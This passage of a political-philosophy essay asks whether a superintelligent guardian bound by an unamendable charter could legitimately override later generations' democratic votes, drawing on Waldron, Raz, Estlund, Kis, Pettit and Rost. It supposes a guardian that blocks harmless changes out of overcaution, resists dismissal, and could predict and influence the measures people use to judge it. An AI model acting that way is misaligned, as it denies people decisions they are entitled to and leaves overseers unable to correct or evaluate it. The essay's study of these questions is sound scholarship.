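Waldron disputes the usual assumption that outcome-related reasons favour courts. He rejects both of the advantages claimed for them, that judges see how a law affects a real person and that they must explain their decisions. By the time a case reaches a supreme court, he says, little of the individual story is left, and campaigners have often chosen the plaintiff to represent a general position. Legislatures can also respond to individual cases, as New Jersey did in 1994 when it created a register of sex offenders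 after a sex offender murdered a girl named Megan Kanka.

Waldron compares the quality of reasoning in two treatments of abortion. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade* is about fifty pages long, and a few paragraphs of it address the moral importance of reproductive choice and the status of the fetus. When the House of Commons debated a bill to liberalise abortion law in 1966, its discussion of such questions filled about a hundred pages of the official record. Even Norman St John-Stevas, who voted against the bill, praised the way its sponsor had introduced it. Waldron suspects that judges dwell on texts and precedents because they are uneasy about their own authority.

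One admirable debate is weak evidence about legislatures in general, especially since the parties had suspended their usual discipline for it. Waldron accepts that legislators can also act recklessly or repeat slogans. He concludes only that outcome-related reasons do not establish a clear case for courts, which seems fair.

A superintelligence need not share the unease of judges, but the charter requires it to apply a text that is old by year 120. The successors have spent thirty years asking whether a life without jealousy would be good for a child. The guardian must instead decide whether such a life counts as a redesign of human nature in the sense the adopters intended, which is the kind of detour Waldron complains about.

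Waldron thinks process-related reasons are much more one-sided. He imagines a citizen who has lost an argument about rights and asks why some five hundred legislators should decide the matter for her and a quarter of a billion others. He answers that she had the same vote as everyone else in choosing them. She then asks why the legislators who agreed with her did not get more weight. He replies that majority voting gives each opinion the most weight it can have if all opinions are to count equally.

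The answers are weaker when nine judges make the decision. An elected president nominated them and elected senators confirmed them, which gives them some democratic legitimacy, but they do not answer to voters as legislators do. They also settle their own disagreements by majority vote, often five to four. Waldron sees no argument from fairness for this, because judges represent nobody and so have no claim to equal weight in the decision.

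A successor who asked the guardian's defenders the same questions would get even worse answers. The guardian decides because people who died before she could vote gave it that power. Legislators who agreed with her got no extra weight because the guardian gave no weight to any vote. Waldron calls judicial review "a rather insulting form of disenfranchisement" even though Americans who dislike their Supreme Court can elect presidents and senators who will in time appoint different judges. The successors cannot change the guardian even that slowly.

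The philosopher Joseph Raz thinks that only outcomes matter in choosing a procedure for protecting rights. Waldron answers with the example of self-determination. Most people think a society has some reason to settle its own disagreements about rights rather than let a neighbour or former colonial power dictate the answer. They can think this without expecting the foreigners to decide badly. If Jefferson was right to compare generations to separate nations, later generations have the same reason to resist the generation that adopted the guardian.

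### When a majority is a tyrant

The usual reply is that majorities can be tyrants. Waldron agrees, but he thinks people use the word "tyranny" too freely. In a dispute about rights, somebody will nearly always regard the other side's position as tyrannical, and both sides do in the abortion debate.

Waldron divides people in two ways, by whether they win or lose a vote and by whether the vote is about their rights. In the epidemic described earlier, the two divisions match. The healthy majority votes to force the infected minority to work, so the infected are outvoted and lose their freedom. This is the kind of majority tyranny that ought to worry us, as it was when white legislators outvoted black legislators in favor of white privilege.

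Waldron has another reason not to defend that vote. Ronald Dworkin persuaded him that the passengers in an overcrowded lifeboat should not decide by majority vote which of them to throw overboard, though they might vote on a general rule, such as drawing straws. A majority vote to condemn an identified group to forced labour is very much like a vote on which passenger to throw overboard.

In the vote on jealousy, by contrast, the one-fifth who lost do not lose any rights of their own. If anyone does, it is the children, who are not yet born and cannot vote. Abortion has the same structure, since its opponents believe that the victims are fetuses. Waldron still treats it as a matter of reasonable disagreement, because men and women of goodwill take both sides and their opinions do not follow their interests. The successors' disagreement appears to be of the same kind, so the possible harm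 to children may not be a reason for the guardian to step in. There would be more cause for suspicion if only prospective parents had supported the change, since they have something to gain from it.

### When the assumptions fail

Waldron concedes that his argument may not hold where one of its assumptions is false. He takes seriously the American doctrine that courts should give special protection to "discrete and insular minorities", groups that prejudice has cut off from the alliances other groups use to win votes. Judges who sympathise with such a minority can protect it more safely than elected politicians can, because they have less to fear from public anger, and a guardian would have nothing to fear from it.

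Even then, Waldron does not think judicial review is automatically justified. Judges may share the majority's prejudice, and ordinary people may be more sympathetic to the minority than the elite is. He also points out that court rulings against segregation in the 1950s were not enough, and that Congress eventually had to pass the Civil Rights Act. A guardian could be free of its own society's prejudices and still enforce those of the adopters, for example about who counts as "anyone" in the rights clause.

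Any of the assumptions might fail in a society 120 years from now. It might have replaced its elected legislature with assemblies chosen by lot, and it would then be unclear whether the first assumption had failed or people had found another way to give everyone an equal say. The guardian might also cause an assumption to fail. Waldron mentions speculation that American state legislatures behave irresponsibly because they know the courts will correct them, though he does not know how far this is true. The successors might get used to voting carelessly and leaving the guardian to stop the worst of it. Its defenders could then cite this carelessness as a reason to keep the guardian.

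It would be more dangerous if the successors lost their commitment to rights. They might come to believe that the infected, or the members of some religion, do not matter. Waldron's objection would then lose most of its force, because it relies on people who lose a vote being confident that most of their fellow citizens take their rights seriously.

Someone would have to judge whether that had happened. The adopters cannot, since they know nothing about that later society. A majority that had stopped caring about rights would probably insist that it still cared. If the guardian decided, it would be ruling on the extent of its own power. Waldron would not consider this complaint decisive, because whoever has the last word, including a majority, judges their own case. A better complaint is that nobody could correct the guardian if it misjudged the state of the society, whereas later voters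 could correct a majority that did.

The charter does not require the guardian to judge whether the successors respect rights, because its instructions are the same either way. Waldron says that people who defend judicial review by pointing to a society's failings should do so openly, and he allows that its drawbacks may then be worth accepting "for the time being". The charter's adopters had no such failings to point to, and they set no time limit.

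### Applying the objection to the charter

The contested-values clause is the most vulnerable to Waldron's objection. Nothing in the example suggests that the successors fail any of the assumptions when they vote on jealousy. The clause also covers questions on which thoughtful people are likely to keep disagreeing, so the second and third premises will nearly always hold for it.

Waldron's objection is stronger against some uses of the rights clause than others. It is weak against a guardian that stops a majority from enslaving a despised minority, since nobody who takes rights seriously defends slavery. But the clause also applies to disputes such as assisted dying, where people on both sides appeal to rights. When the guardian settles one of those, it overrules people who also take rights seriously, and it needs to explain to them why their views did not count.

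With the irreversibility clause, the fourth premise supports both sides. If the successors voted to hand all future decisions to a hereditary council, they would deny everyone born later an equal say, so anyone who accepts Waldron's premise has a reason to want that vote stopped. Most disputes would be less clear. If the successors wanted to exterminate a species of mosquito that carries malaria, nobody could undo the extinction, but people could reasonably disagree about whether the loss was serious enough to matter. The guardian would be imposing one answer.

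The no-dismissal clause determines who will have final authority over everything else. Dworkin argued that when a court correctly protects the rights on which democracy depends, democracy loses nothing. Waldron replied that people still care about fair procedure when the decision is about procedure. If a country excluded women from a decision about how to run its elections, the fact that the decision concerned democracy would not excuse their exclusion. The successors can make the same objection to the adopters' decision, which excluded all of them.

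### Whether a unanimous founding vote helps

The charter's defenders could reply that it was adopted more democratically than any law in history. But Waldron denies that adopting a rule democratically makes the rule democratic. If a people voted to try dictatorship, he says, democratic principles might be a reason to let them, but the result would still be a dictatorship.

González-Ricoy (2013), in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, argues that Waldron is only half right. Political rights, such as the right to vote, are democratic because of their content. Japan's post-war electoral law is therefore democratic even though the Allies largely imposed the constitution on which it rests. Other policies lack such content and are democratic only if they were adopted democratically. When Italians call their ban on nuclear energy democratic, they mostly mean that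 voters supported it in referendums in 1987 and 2011. By the same test, the ban on forced marriage in Japan's constitution was not democratic, however good it was. He leaves open the status of a disputed group of rights, such as schooling, which may fall between the two categories because a democracy needs them to work.

On this account, a unanimous vote could not make the no-dismissal clause democratic, because the clause denies the people political power. The ban on disenfranchisement is democratic whoever wrote it. The vote makes the most difference to the contested-values clause. A rule about jealousy is not a political right, so its democratic standing depends mainly on how people adopted it, and every living adult voted for it.

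Waldron would probably ask who voted for the clause. It was democratic for the people who adopted it, and his remark about dictatorship suggests that they were entitled to live under it if they wished. Their successors, like the Japanese in 1947, have a rule that other people chose for them.

The charter also fails a condition that González-Ricoy borrows from the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman. Ackerman contrasts the apathy and horse-trading of ordinary politics with rare periods when citizens argue at length about fundamental matters and reach a broad consensus. Entrenchment can protect what they decide in such a period from later legislators, as long as a later people can change it by meeting equally demanding conditions. The successors have a good claim to have met those conditions after thirty years of argument and a four-to-one vote, but the guardian still refuses the change.

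### Disagreement about majority rule

Critics have often replied that Waldron's argument also counts against majority rule, which some people reject, because people disagree about procedures as well as about rights. The philosopher Thomas Christiano objects that if a procedure must settle these disagreements too, a society would need a second procedure to choose the first, a third to choose the second, and so on without end. If Waldron can defend majority rule despite the disagreement, his critics can do the same for rights.

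Waldron replies that a society needs some procedure, so it must ask which one is fair, even if its members will disagree about the answer. He argues that considerations such as voice and participation arise only because people disagree, and that someone who goes straight to the right answer about abortion ignores them. He adds that Christiano has not shown that the regress is a problem.

This reply does not prove that simple majorities should always prevail, but the successors do not need it to. Their 80% vote would also have passed under a two-thirds or three-quarters rule, and under almost any rule that countries use to amend their constitutions. Only a rule close to unanimity would have saved the ban, and a unanimity rule lets one person keep everyone else under the existing law.

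A related reply is that limits on majorities are part of democracy. Rothwell quotes Stephen Holmes, who compares constitutions to rules of grammar, which let people take part in a conversation. She objects that this begs the question, because people disagree about what democracy is. Someone who sees it as protection from domination may regard a bill of rights as the bare minimum, while someone who sees it as majority rule may regard the same bill as domination. Waldron can accept that democracy needs some rules, but he would deny that it needs one about jealousy.

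Kis thinks that Waldron's case against courts would also condemn elected parliaments. Representatives are a tiny part of the population, and most citizens may disagree with what they decide. Rousseau concluded that a people with representatives had put itself into servitude. Waldron appeals to equality in reply. Citizens choose representatives by majority vote, and the representatives decide by majority vote, so the result reasonably approximates a vote among everyone. The approximation is often poor, but people can improve it. For example, New Zealand's parliament changed its own electoral system in 1993, although this made the position of sitting members less secure.

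In *Democracy and Disagreement*, Eisgruber (2012) objects that Waldron underestimates how complex the institutions of constitutional self-government are. Eisgruber starts from Thomas Hobbes, who wanted a single absolute sovereign to settle every dispute. It seems too simple to identify a people with its legislature, and a people might well govern itself partly through courts whose members its elected politicians choose. The guardian would fit poorly into such a system because, on the matters the charter covers, nobody shares power with it or chooses who will hold that power next. This makes it much more like Hobbes's sovereign than a court.

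### Which objections count

Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, presses the problem about majority rule further by asking what makes a disagreement reasonable. Some objections to a law carry no weight. One person may oppose it because it gives too much power to the fairies, and another may oppose every law that does not make him king. Estlund calls a disagreement reasonable only if it has the moral weight to defeat a claim to authority. He then finds three claims in Waldron's work that cannot all be true:

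- Political power is illegitimate unless it has a basis to which nobody can reasonably object.
- People can reasonably disagree about every account of justice, fairness and legitimacy.
- Fair majority procedures produce laws with real authority.

The first two claims imply that no government has any authority, because majority rule is also one of the accounts people can reasonably disagree about. This conclusion, known as philosophical anarchism, contradicts the third claim.

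Anarchism would not justify the charter, because if nobody has authority over anybody else, the guardian has none either. The successors' vote to permit parents to have a child without jealousy would lose its authority too, but parents would not need authority over their neighbours to have one.

Waldron's own solution is more useful to the charter's defenders. In a public exchange with Estlund in 1999, he proposed separating the duty to obey a law from the right to enforce it. On his view, people have a duty to obey only if someone can justify the law to them, but the state may enforce a majority's decision even against people who reasonably reject majority rule. A defender of the charter could likewise argue that the successors would have no duty to obey the guardian, but that it would still have the right to enforce the adopters' rules.

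Estlund answers that if enforcement does not require a justification that reasonable people can accept, there is no need to vote, because the state could just enforce the best laws. He thinks the underlying idea, that nobody is anybody else's boss, limits the use of force as much as it limits the duty to obey. I think he is right, and that Waldron would do better to drop the distinction between the two, since it would permit most of what Waldron objects to.

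Estlund recommends admitting that some objections are unreasonable even though the people who make them are neither mad nor wicked. Waldron could then call objections to giving everyone a fair say unreasonable in this sense. The risk is that the charter's defenders will say the same about the successors' objections to the guardian. But people who reject majority rule usually want extra weight for some opinions, often the opinion that things should stay as they are, whereas a successor who objects to the guardian is asking for no more say than she would give everyone else.

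Estlund also doubts that fairness can explain why majority decisions have authority. Tossing a coin is fair, yet nobody thinks a parliament should make laws that way. Waldron answers that majority voting gives everyone an equal chance of deciding the outcome and makes that chance as large as possible. For example, suppose you and four others vote between two options, and each of them is equally likely to vote either way. Your vote decides the result if the others split evenly, which happens in 6 of the 16 possible combinations, or 37.5% of the time. If the group drew one ballot from a hat instead, yours would decide the result only 20% of the time.

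Estlund asks why this chance should matter so much, since it shrinks as the number of voters grows. Among 101 voters it is about 8%, so anyone who wanted to maximise it should prefer very small legislatures. Waldron prefers large, diverse ones whose members debate before they vote. Estlund suggests that the best explanation for this preference is that such legislatures are more likely to decide wisely. We could have grounds for believing that without already knowing the right decisions, just as scientists can trust a method of investigation before they know what it will find.

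The guardian treats the successors less fairly than a coin toss would, because a coin toss would have given those who wanted to permit children without jealousy an even chance, and the charter gave them none. But if Estlund is right, fairness is only part of what gives a vote its authority, and the rest comes from its tendency to produce good decisions. He does not want this to justify rule by a wise elite, because people can reasonably disagree about who is wise. The guardian's defenders will reply that a superintelligence would be so much better than any human assembly at deciding correctly that nobody could reasonably deny its advantage.

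## Whether a wiser guardian may settle the disagreement

Waldron's objection concerns people who disagree as rough equals, but the guardian would be far more capable than any of them. If it understands children, jealousy and their long-term effects much better than any assembly does, a defender can argue that the successors should defer to it, as a patient defers to a surgeon. Joseph Raz developed the best-known theory of how better judgement can give someone authority.

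### Raz's two conditions

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is legitimate if people are likely to follow the reasons that already apply to them better by obeying it than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates Raz's account of authority with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable slides from the marina. The members want the club to run well, and the board is better placed to weigh the risks and benefits of slides. If Raz's account holds for the board, a member should treat the ban as replacing the reasons the board has already weighed, as a court's verdict replaces the two parties' arguments, rather than weigh the ban against her wish to use a slide. The board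 must base its rules mainly on reasons that apply to the members.

Raz adds an independence condition, under which someone has authority over a matter only if deciding it well is more important than letting people decide it for themselves. Suppose a matchmaker's couples are always happier than couples who chose each other. Most people would still deny that she has the authority to order anyone to marry, because they think it matters that people choose their own spouses.

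The rights clause meets this standard well. Everyone has a reason not to enslave others, and a frightened majority would probably act on that reason better by obeying the guardian. Hardly anyone thinks it more important for people to make up their own minds about slavery than to avoid practising it. The irreversibility clause also meets the standard fairly well when a superintelligence could foresee a disaster that people could not.

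Even apart from the independence condition, the guardian's wisdom does not support the contested-values clause, because the guardian does not use its superior judgement when it applies the clause. It enforces a rule that ordinary people wrote 120 years earlier. The charter would require it to refuse even if it concluded that children without jealousy would flourish. The clause's justification depends instead on whether the adopters were better judges of the matter than the successors, and nothing in the case suggests that they were.

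A defender could rewrite the clause so that the guardian blocked only the changes to human nature it judged to be mistakes. The normal justification thesis might then support the guardian's authority, but the independence condition would become a serious obstacle. Many people think deciding for oneself matters most on questions such as how to raise children and what kind of children to have. The defender could reply that the children will suffer from any mistake. That reply would be decisive if parents planned something plainly cruel, but the successors disagree about whether a life without jealousy is worse at all.

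Placani points out that people may have no common scale for comparing deciding well with deciding for themselves, so they may be unable to tell whether the independence condition is met. If the guardian settled this for them, it would be deciding which choices they should make on their own.

The no-dismissal clause conflicts with Raz's theory more directly. On his account, authority depends on continuing to do better than people would do without it, and it can cover some matters and not others. The guardian might have authority over epidemics but none over marriage. It might also lose its authority if the successors became better judges or built a newer system whose advice they had more reason to follow, yet the clause would still keep it in power.

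The thesis is also probably not a complete account of political legitimacy. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that it does not capture when a democratic authority is legitimate. If an elected government and a military junta would issue the same laws, with the same good effects, people would follow their reasons equally well under either. The thesis alone therefore cannot explain why many of them would regard only the elected government as entitled to rule.

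### Kis's better procedure

Kis's reply to Waldron also relies on better decisions, but he compares procedures, not people. He thinks a community may bind itself to the procedure more likely to decide correctly, even if all its members are rational and well-meaning. People can judge which procedure that is without first agreeing on the correct decisions, by looking at how much information each procedure uses and what incentives it creates.

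He first compares referendums with parliaments. The Condorcet jury theorem seems to favour referendums. It concerns a vote between two options, one of them correct, in which each person votes independently and is slightly more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, a majority of 1,001 will be right more than 99.9% of the time, and a majority of a whole nation will almost never be wrong.

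Kis thinks this conclusion is wrong because each voter's chance of being right does not stay fixed as the electorate grows. Learning about an issue takes time, and a voter among millions has almost no chance of changing the result, so it is rational for her to stay fairly ignorant. If ignorance leads many voters to the same error, their mistakes do not cancel out. If each of 1,001 voters independently had a 45% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong more than 99.9% of the time. Members of parliament have more time, paid advisers and a realistic chance of affecting the outcome, so Kis expects them to be better informed.

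He makes a similar case for constitutional courts. Even conscientious politicians may go along with a popular mistake because they believe their opponents would do more harm in office. Judges do not face that choice, and they must hear individuals whose group is too weak to influence an election. A guardian appears to have these advantages to a much greater degree, since it would know more than any parliament and would not face elections.

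But Kis also requires that the community keep control of those it empowers, either by removing them or by overruling their decisions. Voters control members of parliament mainly by removing them. They cannot remove judges, so in his view a legislature must be able to overrule a court by amending the constitution. Amendment may be difficult, but it should not be impossible for a broad and lasting coalition with strong popular support. A four-to-one vote after thirty years of argument would seem to show such support, but the charter permits neither removing the guardian nor overruling it.

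Treating the successors equally would not make up for their lack of control. Kis imagines a voting machine that occasionally and unpredictably counts every yes as a no and vice versa. It treats all voters alike, and no single vote was likely to matter anyway, but voters would rightly feel insulted because the machine disregards what they meant. The guardian also treats the successors alike when it disregards all their votes.

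Kis's argument about information supports the charter less than it first seems to, at least on jealousy. He believes that ordinary people can understand any question of political morality if they have enough information, and that the information probably reaches them in the long run. The usual argument for relying on better-informed officials is that decisions cannot wait that long, but the successors' decision waited three decades.

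Kis's argument also assumes that the adopters and their successors form a single collective agent, which is in doubt after 120 years. In his view, a group becomes such an agent by settling on a common way of making decisions. Even if the two groups do not form one agent, his comparison of procedures still holds, because who adopted a procedure does not affect the quality of its decisions. The successors may therefore have a good reason to adopt a guardian, or to keep the one they have, but this gives the adopters no standing to act on that reason for them.

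Kis describes a joint commitment whose parties need not belong to a single people. States that create an international human rights court bind one another and jointly own its decisions. This might have been a model for binding later generations, except that each state agrees to join, while those generations would be bound without their consent.

### Experts and bosses

Estlund's later work attacks the step from knowing better to having a right to rule. As Bleeding Heart Libertarians explains, he finds three claims in the usual arguments for rule by the knowledgeable, which philosophers call epistocracy:

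- Some political questions have correct answers.
- Some people know more of those answers, or find them more reliably.
- Their greater knowledge justifies giving them authority over everyone else.

Estlund accepts the first two claims and rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. His example in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* is medicine. Deferring to a doctor is sensible, but her right to operate on you comes mainly from your consent, not her expertise. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority needs some other basis, and expertise does not automatically provide one.

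The law sometimes draws the same distinction. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether offenders will commit further crimes. The program could inform a sentence but not determine it. Later research found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers, but even excellent predictions would not give it the right to decide who goes to prison.

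Estlund allows that expertise could justify authority if the claim to expertise were acceptable to a wide range of reasonable people, including many who are mistaken. In a Cato Unbound exchange (2006), he wrote that Catholics might hold the correct view of what the law should require and still not be "legitimate bosses over the rest of us." He said the same of economists. He conjectured that no way of dividing people into those who know and those who do not would be generally acceptable.

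People might agree that a superintelligence is wiser than they are, just as nobody disputes that a calculator is better at arithmetic. They disagree about which humans are wise partly because the candidates are similar in ability and have interests of their own. *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's objection does not block every argument for rule by the knowledgeable, and it may not block an argument for the guardian.

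Waldron gives a reason to doubt that a wiser guardian could settle the disagreement, at least where values are in dispute. Suppose there is an objectively correct answer about whether parents may have children who lack jealousy. Waldron argues that its existence would not help, because people would still have only their beliefs about it, and each side would believe it had found the answer. Scientists who disagree can often agree on an experiment to settle the matter, but people who disagree about ethics share no comparable method. A successor who thinks jealousy is part of love might hear the guardian's contrary opinion and conclude that the guardian does not understand love.

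According to Bet On It's *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not be allowed to vote. His argument only needs to show that incompetent people are not entitled to hold power over others, not that experts are entitled to power. Compared with a superintelligence, everyone in later generations might count as incompetent.

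Later generations would be less wise than the guardian, but so would the people who voted for its charter. If falling short of a superintelligence disqualifies people from making political decisions, the charter's adopters were disqualified too, and their instructions have no authority. If ordinary human judgment is enough, later generations are as qualified as the adopters were.

Greater expertise may not lead to better results. *Estlund on Epistocracy* suggests that a society's options may depend on who makes the decision. For example, a self-governing people might be able to try a policy, regret it and willingly accept the burden of reversing it, while people under a guardian might resist the same policy from the start. A guardian could therefore choose the best option available to it and still do worse than a people who chose imperfectly from better options.

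### Checking the guardian's record

A long record of good judgement might persuade people who would not simply take the guardian's word that it is wise. Suppose the guardian makes 300 independent decisions whose results people can check, and all of them turn out to be right. An adviser that was wrong one time in a hundred would have only about a 5% chance of matching that record. Later generations could then be fairly confident that the guardian was wrong less than 1% of the time, at least about decisions of that sort.

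The guardian's refusals are much harder to check than its approvals, because nobody sees what would have happened if it had allowed the change. A parole board that never released anyone might seem to have a perfect record, since no parolee would reoffend. An overcautious guardian could similarly block many harmless changes without leaving evidence of its mistakes.

Rost adds that the guardian would change the society in which it acted, so people would struggle to work out how they would have fared without it, and that it could predict and influence the measures they would use to judge it. Legislatures can evaluate central banks, which also change the economies they manage, because legislators and their advisers understand inflation figures well enough. But a superintelligent guardian might be the only one able to tell whether a measure still tracked what people cared about.

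This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on Raz, because he thinks people must be able to know that an authority meets his conditions. Otherwise they would obey the right authority only by luck. *Authority and Expertise* similarly argues that if an expert's authority is supposed to compensate for people's unreliability, obeying the expert must not expose them to very similar problems. Successors who are too easily misled to decide about jealousy may also be too easily misled to decide when to trust the guardian.

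People can sometimes check work they could not have done themselves, as when they follow a mathematical proof line by line. The successors could ask the guardian to publish forecasts, let some decisions go ahead against its advice, and compare the results. They could also consult other AI systems, provided these did not share the guardian's errors. If the guardian had repeatedly warned of disasters that then happened, it would be foolish to ignore its next warning.

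However, such a record would mostly concern facts. It could show that the guardian accurately predicts how happy children without jealousy would be, but not how much happiness matters compared with the kinds of love they might miss. People can also learn about values from experience, and might come to respect the guardian's moral advice after following it for decades. But their acceptance wouldn't be much evidence unless they were free to reject the advice.

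Even successors convinced of the guardian's wisdom might reasonably refuse to give it permanent power. Placani discusses the philosopher Michael Bratman's example of a man who believes a very tall ladder is stable but will not climb it until he has checked, because so much depends on his being right. Giving up the power to dismiss the guardian is much riskier than climbing a ladder, since a mistake could harm everyone who came later.

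### The kindly master

Some philosophers would object to the guardian even if its record were perfect. Philip Pettit and other republicans (the political tradition, not the American party) define freedom as non-domination, which means that no one has uncontrolled power over you, as the neighbour with the rifle did in the earlier example. Their standard example is a slave with a kind master, who never beats him, lets him choose his work and perhaps never gives him an order. Republicans say the slave is not free because he can live as he likes only while his master allows it, although he would be as free as anyone if freedom meant only the absence of interference.

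Laws interfere with people too, but on Pettit's view they need not dominate anyone if citizens share equally in controlling those who make and enforce them. The guardian does not meet this condition because later generations have no control over it.

A defender might reply that the guardian is much more constrained than a master because it cannot act on a whim. Its charter specifies what to block, and the case assumes that it always obeys. But if the kindly master's late father had written detailed rules about when to interfere with the slave, and the master followed them exactly, the slave would still have no say in his master's conduct. He could predict it better, which would be worth something.

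The defender's better reply is that the guardian prevents domination as well as causing it. Without the guardian, four-fifths of the successors might be able to enslave the rest, and a minority living at the mercy of its neighbours is not free by Pettit's standard either. This is a good argument for a protector that the majority cannot easily remove. It is a weaker defence of the charter, because the minority has no more control over the guardian than the majority has. It may be better for the minority to depend on the guardian than to be threatened by its neighbours, but it might prefer a protector it could partly control.

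### Rost's six conditions

Rost brings several of these worries together. He argues that theories of government have always assumed what he calls cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and ruled have minds of roughly the same kind and power. To examine what happens without it, he draws six conditions from political theory and AI safety research, and he considers an arrangement inadequate if it fails any of them.

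He first applies the conditions to existing institutions, including central banks and the European Commission. He then considers a superintelligence with a limited role in government, such as monitoring threats to human survival. He assumes that it at least tries to do its job, that human institutions can suspend, replace or dissolve it, and that its mandate needs regular renewal.

| Condition | What it asks | Rost's finding |
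|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can the authority justify its power in a way people can assess? | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can people make it explain itself and face consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Do people effectively control its power to interfere? | Fails, and needs new theory |
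| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where more local bodies cannot, and stay within its limits? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the wider system cope if it fails? | Fails, but better design might help |

The subsidiarity condition fails because the better the superintelligence performs, the more tasks legislatures will hand to it, and in a crisis they may approve actions beyond its mandate. Independent review of its limits might slow this down. The resilience condition fails because so much depends on one system. Several systems that checked one another might reduce that risk.

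Rost does not think institutional design can repair the other two failures. The legitimacy condition fails because citizens cannot assess a justification they cannot understand. He distinguishes opacity, where people lack the tools to inspect the system's reasoning, from incomprehensibility, where no human mind could follow the reasoning even with full access. Better tools could fix only opacity. The non-domination condition fails because the gap in ability itself gives the superintelligence uncontrolled power. A legal right to override the superintelligence is of little use if people lack the practical ability to exercise that right.

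He also argues that checks on power would no longer be independent of one another under a superintelligence. A central bank that explains its reasoning badly still has to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders. But requiring explanations from a superintelligence, judging its answers and deciding when to impose consequences would all depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate it. If they lack that ability, all these checks weaken together. This seems right, and it means that adding more human committees would not help much.

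Rost's argument about legitimacy is less convincing. He says a superintelligence would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people could follow. But people can often understand the case for a decision without understanding how anyone arrived at it. A superintelligence might find a crack in a bridge by methods no engineer could follow, and still show engineers the crack. Rost acknowledges that technical progress might solve the problem if it turned out to be opacity.

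When the guardian refuses the vote on jealousy, the successors can easily understand why. The adopters told it to block attempts to redesign human nature, and it judges this to be one. The successors do not accept that this reason should bind them, which is a bigger problem for the charter than any difficulty in understanding the guardian.

Rost considers the objection that his result is circular because he takes his standards from theories in which public justification and popular control are already valued. He answers that existing institutions vary in how well they meet these standards, and that central banks, for example, largely satisfy the accountability condition. This shows that the standards can be met, but humans run almost all the institutions he tests, so it does not show that the standards are fair to a superintelligence. Someone who cares only about outcomes could still reject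 them. Rost answers that person better when he argues that people need some independent way to tell whether the outcomes are good.

His argument about non-domination is the most damaging to the charter. The arrangement he examines can be overridden and needs regular renewal, but he worries that a large gap in ability would make those safeguards useless in practice. The charter has neither safeguard. Deleting the no-dismissal clause would give the successors a right to dismiss the guardian, but they might still depend on the guardian to let them use it.

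## Which forms of override answer the objections

Many objections to the charter depend on the guardian's refusals being final and on nobody being able to dismiss it, so a weaker override might escape them. Lawyers already distinguish strong from weak judicial review. Under strong review, as Waldron defines it, a court can refuse to apply a statute and establish that no court will apply it in future, which leaves the statute without effect. Under weak review, a court can announce that a statute violates rights but must still apply it. Waldron argues against strong review. In his reply, *The Core of an Uneasy Case for Judicial Review* (2008), Fallon treats strong and weak review as regions of a spectrum. A rule that nobody can ever change is at one end, and a rule that takes one vote more than a bare majority to change is near the other.

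A guardian could have any of five powers, which take progressively less from the successors:

| Form of override | What happens to the vote on jealousy | What the successors lose |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent veto | The guardian blocks it for good | The decision, and any means of getting it back |
| Veto that a supermajority can remove | It takes effect if enough people vote to lift the block | The power to decide by simple majority |
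| Veto that the legislature can set aside | It takes effect if legislators openly overrule the guardian | The chance to act without a public confrontation |
| Delay, then a second vote | It takes effect if people vote the same way again | Time |
| Public warning | It takes effect at once | No decision, though the warning may sway them |

The successors voted four to one, so they would probably have got their way under every form except the first. The choice is harder for the forced-labour vote during the epidemic, because a warning protects the infected only if the majority listens, while a permanent veto protects them whatever the majority does.

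### Vetoes that a legislature can set aside

Canada has had a veto of this kind since 1982. Section 33 of its bill of rights, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets the national parliament or a provincial legislature declare that a law will operate despite certain rights. The declaration lapses after five years unless the legislature renews it. Legislators cannot use the clause to set aside the right to vote.

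Canada's notwithstanding clause has had mixed results. After the Supreme Court struck down a Quebec law requiring commercial signs to be only in French, the province used the clause to pass a milder law covering only outdoor signs. It later allowed other languages outdoors too, as long as French was more prominent. In 2022 Ontario used the clause to stop school workers from striking, but other unions threatened to join them and the government soon repealed the law. Quebec also used the clause in 2019 to ban religious clothing for some public employees. The ban caused an outcry, but voters gave the governing party more seats at the next election.

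This arrangement largely answers Waldron's objection because elected politicians make the final decision, but it does much less for an unpopular minority. Ontario's school workers had powerful allies, but the Muslim women affected by Quebec's ban had too few. The infected minority would be even worse off, because the people who voted to enslave them could also vote to override the guardian's refusal.

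Waldron has doubts even about arrangements like this. He argues that a court's ruling is hard to overrule because of its prestige, which puts anyone who dislikes the ruling at a disadvantage. Fallon answers that almost every procedure makes change harder. Elections are years apart, for example, and a bill must pass several readings. That seems a good answer for courts, but Waldron's worry is more serious with a superintelligence, because legislators might hardly dare to overrule something they know to be far more intelligent than they are.

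A guardian that could only issue public warnings would not overrule anyone, so it would not need a right to rule. British courts have a similar power. They can declare that a statute is incompatible with human rights, but as *On Judicial Review* (Tribe, Waldron and Tushnet, 2005) discusses, they could not remove anti-terrorist legislation from the statute book or decline to apply it. The guardian's warnings could still be so persuasive that voting became a formality, unless later generations had other AI systems to consult.

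### Fallon's case for an extra veto

If weaker forms leave minorities exposed, there may be a case for a real veto even in a healthy democracy. Fallon's argument for a veto does not require the guardian to be wiser than the legislature. He accepts, for the sake of argument, Waldron's view that courts are no better than legislatures at identifying rights. He then asks whether a society should give the job to both, so that a law fails if either thinks it violates a fundamental right.

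Fallon's main comparison is with criminal juries. In American federal trials, all twelve jurors must agree to convict. A majority vote with a lower standard of proof would produce more correct verdicts overall, but it would convict more innocent people. Most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one, so they accept more mistakes overall in return for fewer wrongful convictions. Fallon thinks violating a right is likewise usually worse than protecting it too much.

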